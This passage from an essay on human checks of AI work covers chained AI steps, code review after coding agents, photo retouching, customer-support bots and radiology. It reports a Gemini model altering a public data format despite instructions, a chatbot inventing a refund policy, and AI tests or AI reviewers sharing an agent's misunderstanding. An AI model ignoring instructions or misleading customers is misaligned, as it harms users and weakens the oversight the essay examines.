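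The third test was whether AI does less when the tasks that suit it are scattered. Among business processes with the same share of suitable steps, each standard deviation of additional scatter went with about a third of a standard deviation less AI use. In the occupational data, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the business processes give a better test because people recorded the order of the steps. However, only 4% of those steps counted as done by AI, and the researchers had to infer whether AI did each step from the most similar task in O\*NET.

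These correlations show where people use AI, but not whether anyone checks its work between tasks. Two neighbouring tasks in an occupation may come from conversations with different users who each read every answer. An average run of 1.45 also means that most runs are a single task, which still gets its own check in the model. The data therefore support the prediction that AI use clusters, but they do not show that human checks disappear. Logs of individual jobs could show that if they recorded each time a person opened an intermediate result.

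### What the last check would have to catch

In the model, the person at the end never approves a faulty result. If that person instead catches 80% of faulty results, the three-step chain takes even less time, 9.9 minutes instead of 15.6, because the person approves some faulty work that would otherwise have gone back for another attempt. But 37% of the approved results are then faulty, compared with about 2% if a person did the first two steps without error and AI did only the last. The chain saves about 25 minutes per job over that alternative, so it is worth using only if a faulty result causes less than about 74 minutes of extra work.

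Bringing back the check after the rewrite might not help much. If each check covers only the steps since the previous one and catches 80% of errors, 35% of approved results are still faulty. If the final check also catches 80% of the errors that got past the middle one, the share falls to about 12%. Much of the benefit of an intermediate check therefore comes from giving people two chances to find the same mistake. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), which restates the model, presents chaining as a way to reduce the overhead of using AI. Without a second chance to catch errors, a firm would have less overhead but miss more errors.

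Demirer and colleagues also consider what happens once a firm can redesign its jobs. The firm then pays workers for the skills their jobs require, and a chain requires only the skill to check its last step. In software, someone can judge whether a program gives the right answers without being able to read its code. That person is cheaper to employ but could easily approve a program that works today but has a security hole in a part they never see.

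The final check may also take longer as the chain grows. Demirer and colleagues reply that chaining would still save time if the extra checking for each added step took less time than handling that step separately. This is right, but more human checks could remain than their example suggests. In the three-step job, if each unseen step adds more than 16 seconds to every check that covers it, the check after the rewrite becomes worthwhile again. If each adds more than about five minutes, it is faster for a person to do the first two steps. A programmer who has to understand a rewritten function before approving the program could easily need more than 16 extra seconds.

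Assuming that failures are independent can make the chain look either less useful or more useful than it is. If AI tends to fail at several steps in the same attempt, the chain succeeds more often than the formula predicts. For example, if two steps each succeed 90% of the time and always fail together, the chain succeeds 90% of the time, not 81%. But failures can also repeat from one attempt to the next. Suppose AI gets the rewrite right 30% of the time because it can handle three functions in ten and always fails on the other seven, so retrying doesn't help. The best policy is then to let it try once and return to the old division of labour if it fails. That takes about 30 minutes on average, so the chain saves five minutes instead of 20.

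### Five places to look at a change

Programmers traditionally had five places to catch a mistake: the design, each edit, the tests, the finished change and the release. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a Google project in which people kept some of these checks and gave up others. The team asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon model to speed up the Agent Development Kit, the company's open-source software for building AI agents. The model worked unsupervised for 11 hours overnight and proposed six improvements affecting 32 files.

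| Place | What someone can catch there | Who looked in the overnight run |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A goal that is wrong or too vague | People wrote the goal and supplied the team's coding rules |
| Each edit | A mistake before other code depends on it | Only the model |
| Tests | Behaviour that changed by accident | The model ran all 16,892 |
| Finished change | Faults the tests miss, and code that will be hard to maintain | Engineers, who accepted two of the six improvements |
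| Release | A change that is not ready for users | People, who had told the model not to add its work to the main version |

The two accepted improvements cut the software's preparation time in long sessions by about 40% and made it 21% faster to load. Reviewers rejected the other four, even though the model had run every test and, three minutes before it finished, had found and fixed a bug in its own work. The four may not all have contained errors, since reviewers also reject working code that is not worth maintaining. But a firm that shipped whatever passed the tests would have shipped those four as well.

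In a shorter first run without the team's rules, the model worked for two hours and ran only 216 tests. One of its changes subtly altered a public data format, despite an instruction in the prompt to leave the public interface unchanged. The engineers then gave it written guidelines, which it read before the overnight run. So some of the attention that people might once have given to each edit went into the rules for the whole job.

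The case also differs from the chain in the model, where a person accepts or rejects the whole result. If engineers had to accept all six proposals or none, and each proposal independently had a one-in-three chance of being acceptable, they would accept all six about once in 729 attempts. They could keep two and discard four, so a single review at the end was enough to get something useful from the night's work. Long chains are easier to justify when a reviewer can separate the good parts from the bad. Google published the case to promote a new AI model, so it is not a typical example of overnight runs.

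Of these five places, human attention has fallen most at the individual edit. Claude Code's auto mode has caused the same shift for many users outside Google. People still do much of the work at the design stage, as the frequent rejection of Claude Code's plans suggests. At many firms, they also still decide whether to accept finished changes, but that review is under pressure.

### When review becomes the queue

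Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which developers produced more code with coding agents, but the firms did not ship more software. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French article on what appears to be the same study, reports that review times rose by 49% and requests for review nearly doubled. According to the article, the longer reviews cancelled out all the time agents had saved in writing the code. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, also calls review the next bottleneck.

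One would expect this if firms speed up one step and leave the next unchanged. It also fits the idea of reorganisation thresholds, in which large savings come only when firms rearrange the work, for example by reviewing several changes together. But a firm may also ship no more software than before because its customers don't need more, or because its agents mostly write code that nobody had thought worth paying for.

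Review time includes the time a change waits before anyone reads it, so a longer review time does not mean that reviewers read more carefully. A change can wait three days and then get five minutes of attention. If the number of changes doubles while reviewers have the same hours, each change gets half as much of their time on average. Checking whether this happens requires measuring waiting time and reading time separately.

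Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after coding agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development. This is good evidence that the agents in a particular project did not cause all of the decline there. AI could still be a cause, because developers in the comparison projects may have used AI tools without leaving a visible trace, or brought habits from projects where they worked with agents.

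Other checks became somewhat stronger in Awan's data. Developers tested their code more after agents arrived, and their descriptions of proposed changes became 76.8% longer. A good description can save a reviewer time, but the reviewer may also read it instead of the code, which is risky if an agent misunderstood the task and wrote both.

The queue gives firms a new reason to end review. In the review formula, the checking cost should include the cost of delay as well as the reviewer's wages. If a $2 check delays a change worth $100 a day by half a day, it costs $52. A firm might then drop the check because agents have produced more changes than its staff can read, even if AI has become no more reliable.

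### Tests and AI reviewers

When a firm stops having people read code, it usually replaces them with automated checks. Tests run the program and compare its behaviour with what someone specified, and an AI reviewer reads the change and looks for faults. These checks take hardly any human time, so the firm can run them after every step.

Suppose an AI reviewer in the three-step job catches 80% of bad rewrites, never rejects a good one, and has the model try again whenever it finds a fault. The rewrites that pass are then right 68% of the time instead of 30%, and the human time for the whole chain falls from 15.6 minutes to 6.9. Adding a human check after the rewrite would now make the job three minutes longer, compared with about one minute without the AI reviewer. AI review can therefore replace a human check without being as good as a person, because it makes the rest of the chain reliable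 enough that the human check isn't worth the time.

Adding this AI reviewer can also make the result safer. If the person at the end catches only 80% of faulty results, it reduces the faulty share of approved work from 37% to about 12.5%. That calculation assumes the AI reviewer and the person miss different faults. If both overlook the same subtle ones, the improvement is smaller. The AI reviewer may also misread the task in the same way as the programming agent, as Catalini and colleagues warn.

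Tests have the same weakness if an agent writes them. Suppose a customer asks for a discount on orders "over €100" and the agent also applies it to orders of exactly €100. If the agent writes the test from the same misunderstanding, the program passes. Someone who wrote down the expected result for a €100 order beforehand will catch the mistake without reading any code. So human review can move from the code to the tests, but it remains useful only if a person decides what the tests should require.

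Data on defects could show how well these substitutes work, but raw counts of bug fixes are hard to interpret. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) describes a December 2026 study by Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch of ArtCraft, a set of open-source apps that a small team started with coding agents. Within six weeks, the first seven apps each had about half a million lines of code and about 300 contributors. Bug fixes made up 30–40% of the recorded changes and proposals.

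A high share of bug fixes could mean that the agents wrote poor code, or that hundreds of new contributors quickly found and fixed ordinary mistakes. The study does not establish who fixed the bugs or whether agents helped. The size of the apps does not rule out that people could have read all the code. At 400 lines an hour, reading half a million lines once would take 1,250 hours, or a little over four hours for each of 300 contributors. Researchers could test whether human review helps by randomly assigning some changes to it and others to tests and an AI reviewer alone, then counting the serious faults that users find in each group.

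### How many changes still involve a person

AI generated three-quarters of Google's new code in April 2026, up from half the previous autumn, and engineers still had to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Other firms may be well behind. In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software company Sonar, respondents estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

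Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that about 88% of code changes at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, still needed a person to steer or contribute. AI completed the rest, about one change in eight, without such help. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that AI has automated some components of AI research but "humans remain involved".

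The 88% figure measures steering, not review. A person can steer a change by writing one paragraph at the start and never look at the code, as could have happened in the overnight run if the engineers had shipped everything. An engineer may also carefully read a change that AI produced without any steering. The review rate could therefore be much higher or much lower than 88%.

It also does not show how much AI contributes to the work. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in a November interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true if people still start or adjust most changes while AI does more of the steps in between. To tell whether checks are disappearing, Google would have to count how many times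 a person checks a change between the first instruction and the release, and how many steps AI completes between checks.

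## Photo retouching and customer support, where customers find the errors

In photo retouching and customer support, the customer often makes the last check, whereas in software that person usually works for the firm. If customers will notice a fault and redoing the work is cheap, a firm can stop paying a reviewer and wait for customers to send bad work back. This would not work when the customer cannot spot the fault, as when a manufacturer buys a translation it cannot read.

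### What a recipient's check is worth

The review formula needs one change to include the recipient. Suppose the recipient notices and reports a share r of the errors, and putting each one right costs the firm R. The remaining errors cause the full loss, L. Without a paid reviewer, the average loss per error is then

r·R + (1 − r)·L,

which takes the place of L in the review formula. A paid reviewer adds least where recipients report nearly everything and corrections are cheap.

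Suppose a portrait studio and an online shop use the same editing software, which spoils 10% of images. A reviewer costs $1 per image, catches 80% of the faults and makes no wrong corrections, and redoing an image costs $2. The studio's clients report 90% of faults, and each unreported fault costs the studio $20 in lost orders. The average loss is $3.80 per fault, so a $1 check saves the studio only about 30 cents. The shop's staff report just 10% of faults because they don't have the products in front of them, and a wrong colour that gets onto the website costs $200 in returned goods. The same check saves the shop about $14.40. The shop should therefore keep its reviewer even though the studio, with equally good software, can drop its own.

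### Retouching, one step at a time

A wedding photographer might take 3,000 photos and deliver 500. Someone has to select those 500, correct the colours, retouch skin and backgrounds, and check the finished files. If AI does all of this, the couple can find some kinds of fault much more easily than others.

| Step | What the couple can judge at a glance | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Closed eyes or a blurred face in a delivered photo | A better photo that the software left out |
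| Colour | Orange skin, or two photos of one room that do not match | A dress that is slightly the wrong shade |
| Skin and background | A missing mole, a sixth finger, a ragged edge around the hair | A stranger's face that the software has redrawn |
| Final check | A bad crop | A file too small to print well |

Clients are sometimes better judges than a professional. A retoucher cannot tell whether a mark on someone's chin is a pimple or a childhood scar, but the person in the photo can. It is harder for a wedding couple to check the software's choice of photos. They will notice if there is no picture of the bride's grandmother, but not if the software chose the second-best of eight shots. The photographer can look through the rejected photos, so a professional's check of the selection may still be worth paying for.

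A photographer who keeps the original files can rerun the software in seconds to fix a mistake. Reprinting an album costs money, so a paid final check will probably last longer for printed albums than for online galleries.

Online shops have an added difficulty because both staff and shoppers have to rely on the image. Staff see it first but may have thousands of others to publish that week. Shoppers look at it more closely but cannot compare it with the product until the parcel arrives. If the software has removed a bag's strap along with the background, the shopper sees a neat picture of a bag without a strap. When the bag is returned, the shop can learn little about the cause unless someone compares the bag with the picture. Software can do some of these checks without a person, such as comparing the colours in an image with measurements of the product.

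It is unclear how far studios and shops have dropped their reviewers. There is much less evidence for retouching than for translation, with no comparable series of prices, employment and unreviewed output to test this explanation for 2025 and 2026. A company's announcement of software that can edit a whole wedding's photos overnight shows what a studio could do, but not that any retoucher lost work. Cheaper editing may lead photographers to have more pictures edited. Freelance orders could also fall because shops generate product images and skip the photo shoot, which would not show whether clients catch bad edits.

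The explanation is therefore plausible for retouching but untested. A studio could test it by skipping the final check on a random half of its jobs and counting the images clients send back. A retoucher would then have to examine both halves, because clients may keep an image without noticing its faults.

### From suggested replies to exceptions

Customer support is better documented. In the first widely used arrangement, AI suggested replies and a person decided what to send. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents working for a large company that sells business software. The company introduced an assistant, built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that followed each chat and proposed replies the agents could edit or ignore. The rollout was gradual, so the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't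 have it yet.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, about 30%, and assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. They still followed the suggestions more closely over time, so the reviewers best able to reject a mediocre suggestion became less likely to do so.

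These results come from a stage when people reviewed the output of an old model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on hiring or wages, and they noted that firms might eventually develop AI that replaces the support agents altogether.

Some firms still keep a person in every conversation. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), a L’Oréal adviser once needed about ten minutes and 15 screens to issue a discount code. Now the adviser types a request and AI does the rest. The adviser directs the AI more than they review its work, much as a programmer directs a coding agent.

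In the other arrangement, AI answers the customer and people handle exceptions. A conversation may be transferred to a person when the customer asks for one, when the system finds no answer, or when a rule requires it, such as for every report of fraud. If the AI confidently gives a wrong answer and the customer believes it, nothing triggers a transfer. A human agent who approves suggested replies has a chance to catch that error before the customer reads it.

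Large software companies now sell this second arrangement as a standard product. In June 2026, Salesforce agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, whose AI agent is meant to resolve complex queries from start to finish (Salesforce, 2026). The price shows that Salesforce expects demand for such agents, but it doesn't show how many support workers they have replaced.

### What Klarna changed and what it kept

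Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, introduced an AI customer service assistant in early 2024. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's service chats, according to Klarna's announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as well as human agents did, and reduced repeat inquiries by 25%.

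The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested Klarna's assistant and was less impressed. He found that it repeated the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He called it a filter in front of customer support but praised it for not making things up. A system like that makes few confident errors because it passes difficult questions to people.

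In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality" and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna's new scheme for freelance agents had only two at the time, and heise online's *After AI offensive* pointed out that Klarna's customers had never had to deal only with AI, although many reports treated his remarks as a retreat from AI. By August, according to OODAloop, Klarna was hiring people for more demanding conversations that it had previously outsourced, while also giving AI more to do.

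Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, reported that by the third quarter of 2025 Klarna estimated the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Outsiders cannot easily check such comparisons with human agents. The first month's figures imply about 3,300 conversations per agent. In August 2025 Siemiatkowski equated 1.3 million "errands" a month with about 800 people, or roughly 1,600 each. An errand may involve more than one conversation, or the assistant may have taken on longer cases, but the totals are not enough to tell.

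Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations in that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier, but its active users had grown by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. The cost of customer service alone had already fallen from $0.32 per transaction in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, according to Customer Experience Dive.

In February 2026 Siemiatkowski described a two-tier service in which AI handles basic requests and people provide what he calls VIP service. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* that enthusiastic customers now work for Klarna part-time from home and, according to Siemiatkowski, get excellent satisfaction scores. So Klarna kept exception handling throughout, but it changed who does it and promised that customers could reach a person if they wanted one.

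The effect on jobs is harder to establish. Siemiatkowski says nobody at Klarna lost a job, because the company used fewer outsourced agents and did not replace people who left, but Customer Experience Dive reports layoffs. Munis (2026), in *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, reports that total staff fell from more than 7,000 in 2022 to fewer than 3,000, while Klarna reports a 49% reduction since the end of 2022. Neither figure shows customer service separately, and both probably exclude outsourced agents.

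### Salesforce's missing 4,000

Salesforce put its AI system, Agentforce, on its help website in early 2025. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that by the end of that summer, Benioff said AI and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations. He also said he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company, noted that Benioff had called the reduction a "rebalance" and that many of the staff had moved to sales and other departments, although headlines presented it as 4,000 people losing their jobs to AI. Salesforce later said it had moved hundreds of support engineers, well short of 4,000, to other work and left other posts unfilled. These statements do not show how many of the rest resigned, moved or were dismissed. Salesforce also told TechRadar (*Salesforce CEO says it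 cut 4,000 support jobs*) that AI had reduced the number of support cases, which may explain some of the reduction in staff.

Support costs fell by much less than headcount. Shein (2025), in *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*, reports a 17% reduction in support costs since the start of 2025, compared with a 44% reduction in staff. Running the AI costs money, and people who left partway through the year were still paid for part of it. The two figures may also cover different periods.

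Salesforce has since reported that AI handled 2.6 million conversations and resolved 63% of them, which leaves about 960,000 unresolved. Some of those customers will have reached a person, but others may have given up and received no exception handling. Salesforce's account also does not define "resolved". If a firm counts a conversation as resolved whenever the customer leaves and does not come back, its resolved total will include customers who believed a wrong answer.

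Both Salesforce and Klarna report that customers are about as satisfied with AI as with human agents. But human agents get the harder questions, so this is weaker evidence for AI than it seems. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with simple questions and 70% of those with hard ones. If AI took all the simple questions and satisfied 70% of those customers, it would match the human agents, who would now handle only hard questions, even though they would do much better than AI on the simple ones. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar questions to AI or human agents.

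### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" for phone calls. ITPro reports that the bank justified the cuts by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But according to Information Age, the Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone.

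Weeks later the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised, and called its decision an error. It said it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union said the affected workers could keep their jobs, move within the bank or still take redundancy.

The bank's figure would not have justified the cuts even if it was right. At 38 hours a week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, so removing 2,000 calls would replace their work only if each call took about 51 minutes. If each call took ten minutes, it would replace the work of about nine people. The bank and the union may both have been right about the calls, since the bot could have removed 2,000 while other demand grew by more.

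The reversal is better evidence of poor workforce planning than of AI being unable to do customer support, although it is often used to show the latter. The 45 jobs were less than 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact-centre staff. The bank has also kept expanding its use of AI in this area. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported in July 2026 that the bank was extending an agent that connects customers to the appropriate support. Later cuts, described in Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026), affected technology staff, so they don't show what happened in its call centres. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* reported in November 2026 that the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced questions in parliament over thousands of job cuts. Those cuts involved both AI and moving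 work abroad, so the total does not measure the effect of AI.

These three companies changed how many people they employed and how easily customers could reach one, but none announced that a person would again approve each reply before the customer saw it. Customers are still the main check on what the AI tells them.

### The errors that staff never see

Suppose AI handles 10,000 conversations and gets 500 wrong. Customers notice 300 of these errors, but only 150 reach staff, because the other customers give up or decide that the money isn't worth an argument. Staff never see the other 350 errors, including 200 that nobody notices.

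A firm that judged quality by complaints would estimate the error rate at 1.5%, when it is 5%. Even if staff resolved every complaint correctly, they would correct only 30% of the errors.

Changes in the number of complaints can be just as misleading. If the firm makes it harder to reach a person and only 75 of the errors reach staff, complaints halve although the AI is no better. A real improvement can also look larger than it is. Suppose a new version removes 200 of the errors that customers used to notice and no others. Total errors fall by 40%, from 500 to 300, and nobody notices 200 of those 300. If half of the noticed errors still reach staff, complaints fall by two-thirds, from 150 to 50.

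Klarna's fall in repeat inquiries has a similar weakness as evidence. Customers who come back with the same problem reveal a failure even if they never complain. But customers who believed a wrong answer or gave up have no reason to come back.

The firm could pay someone to read every reply before it goes out. If each check costs $2 and reviewers catch 80% of errors, this would cost $20,000 and reduce unseen errors from 350 to 70 and complaints from 150 to 30. If each complaint costs $10 to resolve and reviewers introduce no errors, the firm would pay about $67 for each unseen error prevented, after subtracting the savings from fewer complaints. It will do so only if it expects to lose at least that much from an error that nobody reports. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned in Customer Experience Dive's report that customers who have bad experiences eventually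 leave. But a firm would find it hard to connect a lost customer with a wrong answer from six months earlier.

A spot check takes much less time. Of the 9,850 conversations that led to no complaint, 350 contain an error, so a random sample of 400 should include about 14. Reading all 400 at ten minutes each takes 67 hours. The reader needs the customer's account and the firm's current rules as well as the conversation, because a wrong answer about a fee can look sensible on its own. The sample would give the firm a reasonable estimate of the error rate.

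### Faults that no customer can detect

Air Canada's chatbot once invented a refund policy, and the airline had to compensate the customer despite arguing that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. Such an error comes to light when the customer asks for the promised money. Had the chatbot wrongly said that no refund was available, the customer would probably have believed it and not asked for one. Customers are therefore less likely to expose errors that deny them something than errors that promise too much. If the system pays out too much, the customer may notice but has little reason to report it.

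Missing explanations make errors even harder for customers to find. In Klarna's first tests, its assistant could not tell people why the company had refused them certain services, according to OODAloop's report. Someone who gets no reason for a refusal cannot tell whether it was a mistake. A false but believable reason would be worse, because it might persuade the person not to ask again.

Other faults harm someone outside the conversation. If the system gives a customer's new address to a former partner who knows the security answers, the caller has no reason to complain and the customer doesn't know the call took place. Customers also can't detect unequal treatment from a single conversation. If an AI waives late fees more often for people who write fluent English, each customer sees only one decision, which may look reasonable. Finding the pattern requires comparing many similar cases.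 A bank could do this by having test customers with identical accounts make the same request, some in fluent English and some in less fluent English, and comparing how often the AI waives the fee.

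## Radiology, where most human readers remain

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals employ more radiologists, and in most departments a person still reads the scan even if software has analysed it first.

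Patients can rarely tell whether someone has misread their scan, so a hospital cannot rely on them to catch mistakes as Klarna can with its customers. That alone would make human review worth more in radiology than in customer support. But radiologists may also have kept their jobs because they do much more than read scans, demand for scans keeps growing, law and payment rules require a doctor, or someone has to be liable for mistakes. These explanations lead to different predictions about how better AI will affect those jobs.

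### More radiologists, and still too few

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every radiology department in the UK answered, found that the health service had the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultants (fully trained specialists) at the end of 2025, 4.3% more than a year earlier. The college, which campaigns for more posts, estimates a shortfall of 2,313, or 32%. Counting vacancies instead would be a poor guide to need, because 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze during the year. AI does not seem to have deterred young doctors, as there were about 11 applicants for each first-year training post in 2025, compared with four in 2013.

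In the United States, the number of practising radiologists grew by only 12% between 2010 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. That barely kept pace with population growth. The American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership* cites a federal projection that supply will meet 90% of demand in 2038. Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts average pay at $520,000 in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% in that time, so the real increase was about 9%.

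Pay is better evidence of demand for radiologists than headcount is. The essay *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* points out that the supply of radiologists is artificially limited, so a fall in demand might lower their pay without reducing their number. Since real pay has risen, demand has probably grown at least as fast as supply.

AI is already common in radiology. Imas counts more than 870 radiology tools approved by US regulators in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* In the UK, 75% of departments use AI, and 58% use it to help interpret images. Nearly three-quarters of the departments that use it for interpretation say it has not affected their workload. One radiologist told the college that AI slows down stroke reporting because the radiologist has to check its answer, often disagrees, and then has to explain why in the report. These are impressions,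 not timings, but American radiologists have similar complaints. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), the radiologist Andrew Moriarity compares today's tools to early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car.

### The half of the job that is not reading

UK consultant radiologists spend 48% of their time reading and reporting on scans, including sessions with trainees. They spend 16% meeting with other specialists about patients, and 10% advising the doctors who order scans and vetting their requests. Much of the rest is teaching and training. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) argue that a tool built to read images cannot do the whole job, partly because it does not take in the medical histories and conversations that radiologists use.

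The college reports a shortfall of 2,313 radiologists, or 32%, which implies that the UK needs about 7,200 full-time radiologists. If AI did all the reading and everything else stayed the same, the UK would need roughly 3,800, somewhat fewer than it has now. Work other than reading scans could therefore support most of today's radiologists, though some of it would also shrink, since much of the teaching is about how to read scans.

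So far, radiologists have not handed over the reading of scans to AI. Reading takes about the same share of their time as in earlier estimates. Consultants spend 60% more time on team meetings than in 2015, but the college does not attribute this to AI. The breadth of the job may protect radiologists later, but it does not explain why they still read so many scans.

In a 2025 comment that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that the number of radiologists was growing even though he knew of no single task at which they beat AI. He suggested that economists may be wrong to treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and that this view seems plausible mainly for jobs we do not know well.

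It is debatable whether AI matches radiologists at every task. According to Understanding AI, models that beat people on benchmarks often do worse in hospitals, and most can diagnose only abnormalities that were common in their training data. Someone still has to look for other abnormalities. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also made good use of clinical history that the AI did not have.

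But radiologists who overrule AI are not always right. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Treatment may have dissolved some of the clots, so 54% is not an error rate. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others rejected almost none. Unless their patients were very different, some of them must have trusted the AI too much or too little.

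### Cheaper reading and more scans

Radiology has absorbed a large gain in productivity before. Hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. According to a study described in the magazine Inside Story, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital were 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year of the change, yet none lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, the use of imaging per insured patient in the United States rose by 60%, without a matching rise in visits to doctors.

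Imas explains that if a lower price increases sales more than proportionally, a firm needs more workers even though each one produces more. If sales barely respond, it needs fewer. Patients seldom choose a scan by its price, but doctors may order more scans when results come back sooner.

AI cannot have had this effect in most UK departments, because it has not yet made reading noticeably faster there. Even so, the number of complex scans in England rose by 9% in a year. The Royal College of Radiologists attributes the growth partly to an ageing population, new guidelines and more cautious doctors. Emergency departments ordered twice as many CT scans in 2023/24 as in 2016/17, while visits per person stayed about the same. Rising demand therefore explains why hospitals want more radiologists, but most of the increase would have happened without AI.

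As with the insurer's letters, growth like this can hide a lot of automation. The number of complex scans has grown by an average of 5.9% a year since 2020, and at that rate it doubles in about 12 years. If software halved the reading time per scan over that time, total reading hours would not change.

### Licences, billing codes and budgets

The case that rules protect radiologists rests partly on a small sample. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* examines ten radiology products that an AI model picked at random. Patients could not legally use any of them without a licensed professional. Only one had a US billing code, which a hospital could use only if a person also did some of the work. Some insurers also refuse to cover malpractice caused by AI, so a hospital that let software read scans alone might lose income and pay the whole cost of a lawsuit.

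Readers of the essay objected that hospitals, not patients, would be the ones to replace radiologists. They also suggested that some uses of AI may be illegal because the products do not work well enough. If regulators are waiting for better accuracy, the law partly results from AI's weaknesses and will change as those weaknesses disappear.

At least one large employer thinks the technology is ready. In March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", provided that regulators allowed it. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that he was speaking about AI's growing use for mammograms and X-rays and saw a chance to save money on radiologists. TechSpot adds that he wants to make screening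 more widely available.

Katz trained in internal medicine and has a budget to balance, so his remark is weak evidence about AI's accuracy, but better evidence of what hospitals would do if the rules changed. Hall (2026), in *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists*, notes that the profession had heard the idea before.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how researchers there asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented cases in which a radiologist had missed something. In the case of a missed brain bleed, 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned. Nearly 75% did when AI had found the bleed, and 50% did when AI had also missed it. That 50% fell to a third among participants who learned how often the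 AI's negative results were wrong.

The way a radiologist works with the AI also affects how people judge the radiologist's errors. In a second experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the warning. That share fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

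This reaction extends beyond American juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy and asked participants to rate how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. When AI had recommended the standard dose, US adults rated following the advice 5.45 on average and rejecting it 4.74. German doctors, who serve as experts in that country's courts, gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When AI had recommended an unusual dose, following or rejecting the advice made no clear difference to the ratings.

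Liability may keep radiologists in the workflow, but it also gives them a reason to agree with the AI. Suppose software flags a scan and the radiologist is 95% sure that nothing is wrong. Ordering another test takes the radiologist little effort, while overruling the software carries a one-in-20 chance of a missed diagnosis with the AI's warning on file. Grayson Baird, who worked on both American studies, says this caution exposes patients to unnecessary tests and anxiety. Over time, radiologists could end up reviewing flagged scans in name only. Reading every scan before seeing the AI's result gives them some legal protection, but then the AI saves no reading time.

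In all of these experiments, a doctor made the final decision. None measured how jurors would judge a hospital that used AI without a radiologist, which would be the best test of whether liability protects radiologists' jobs.

### Why the last tasks become more valuable

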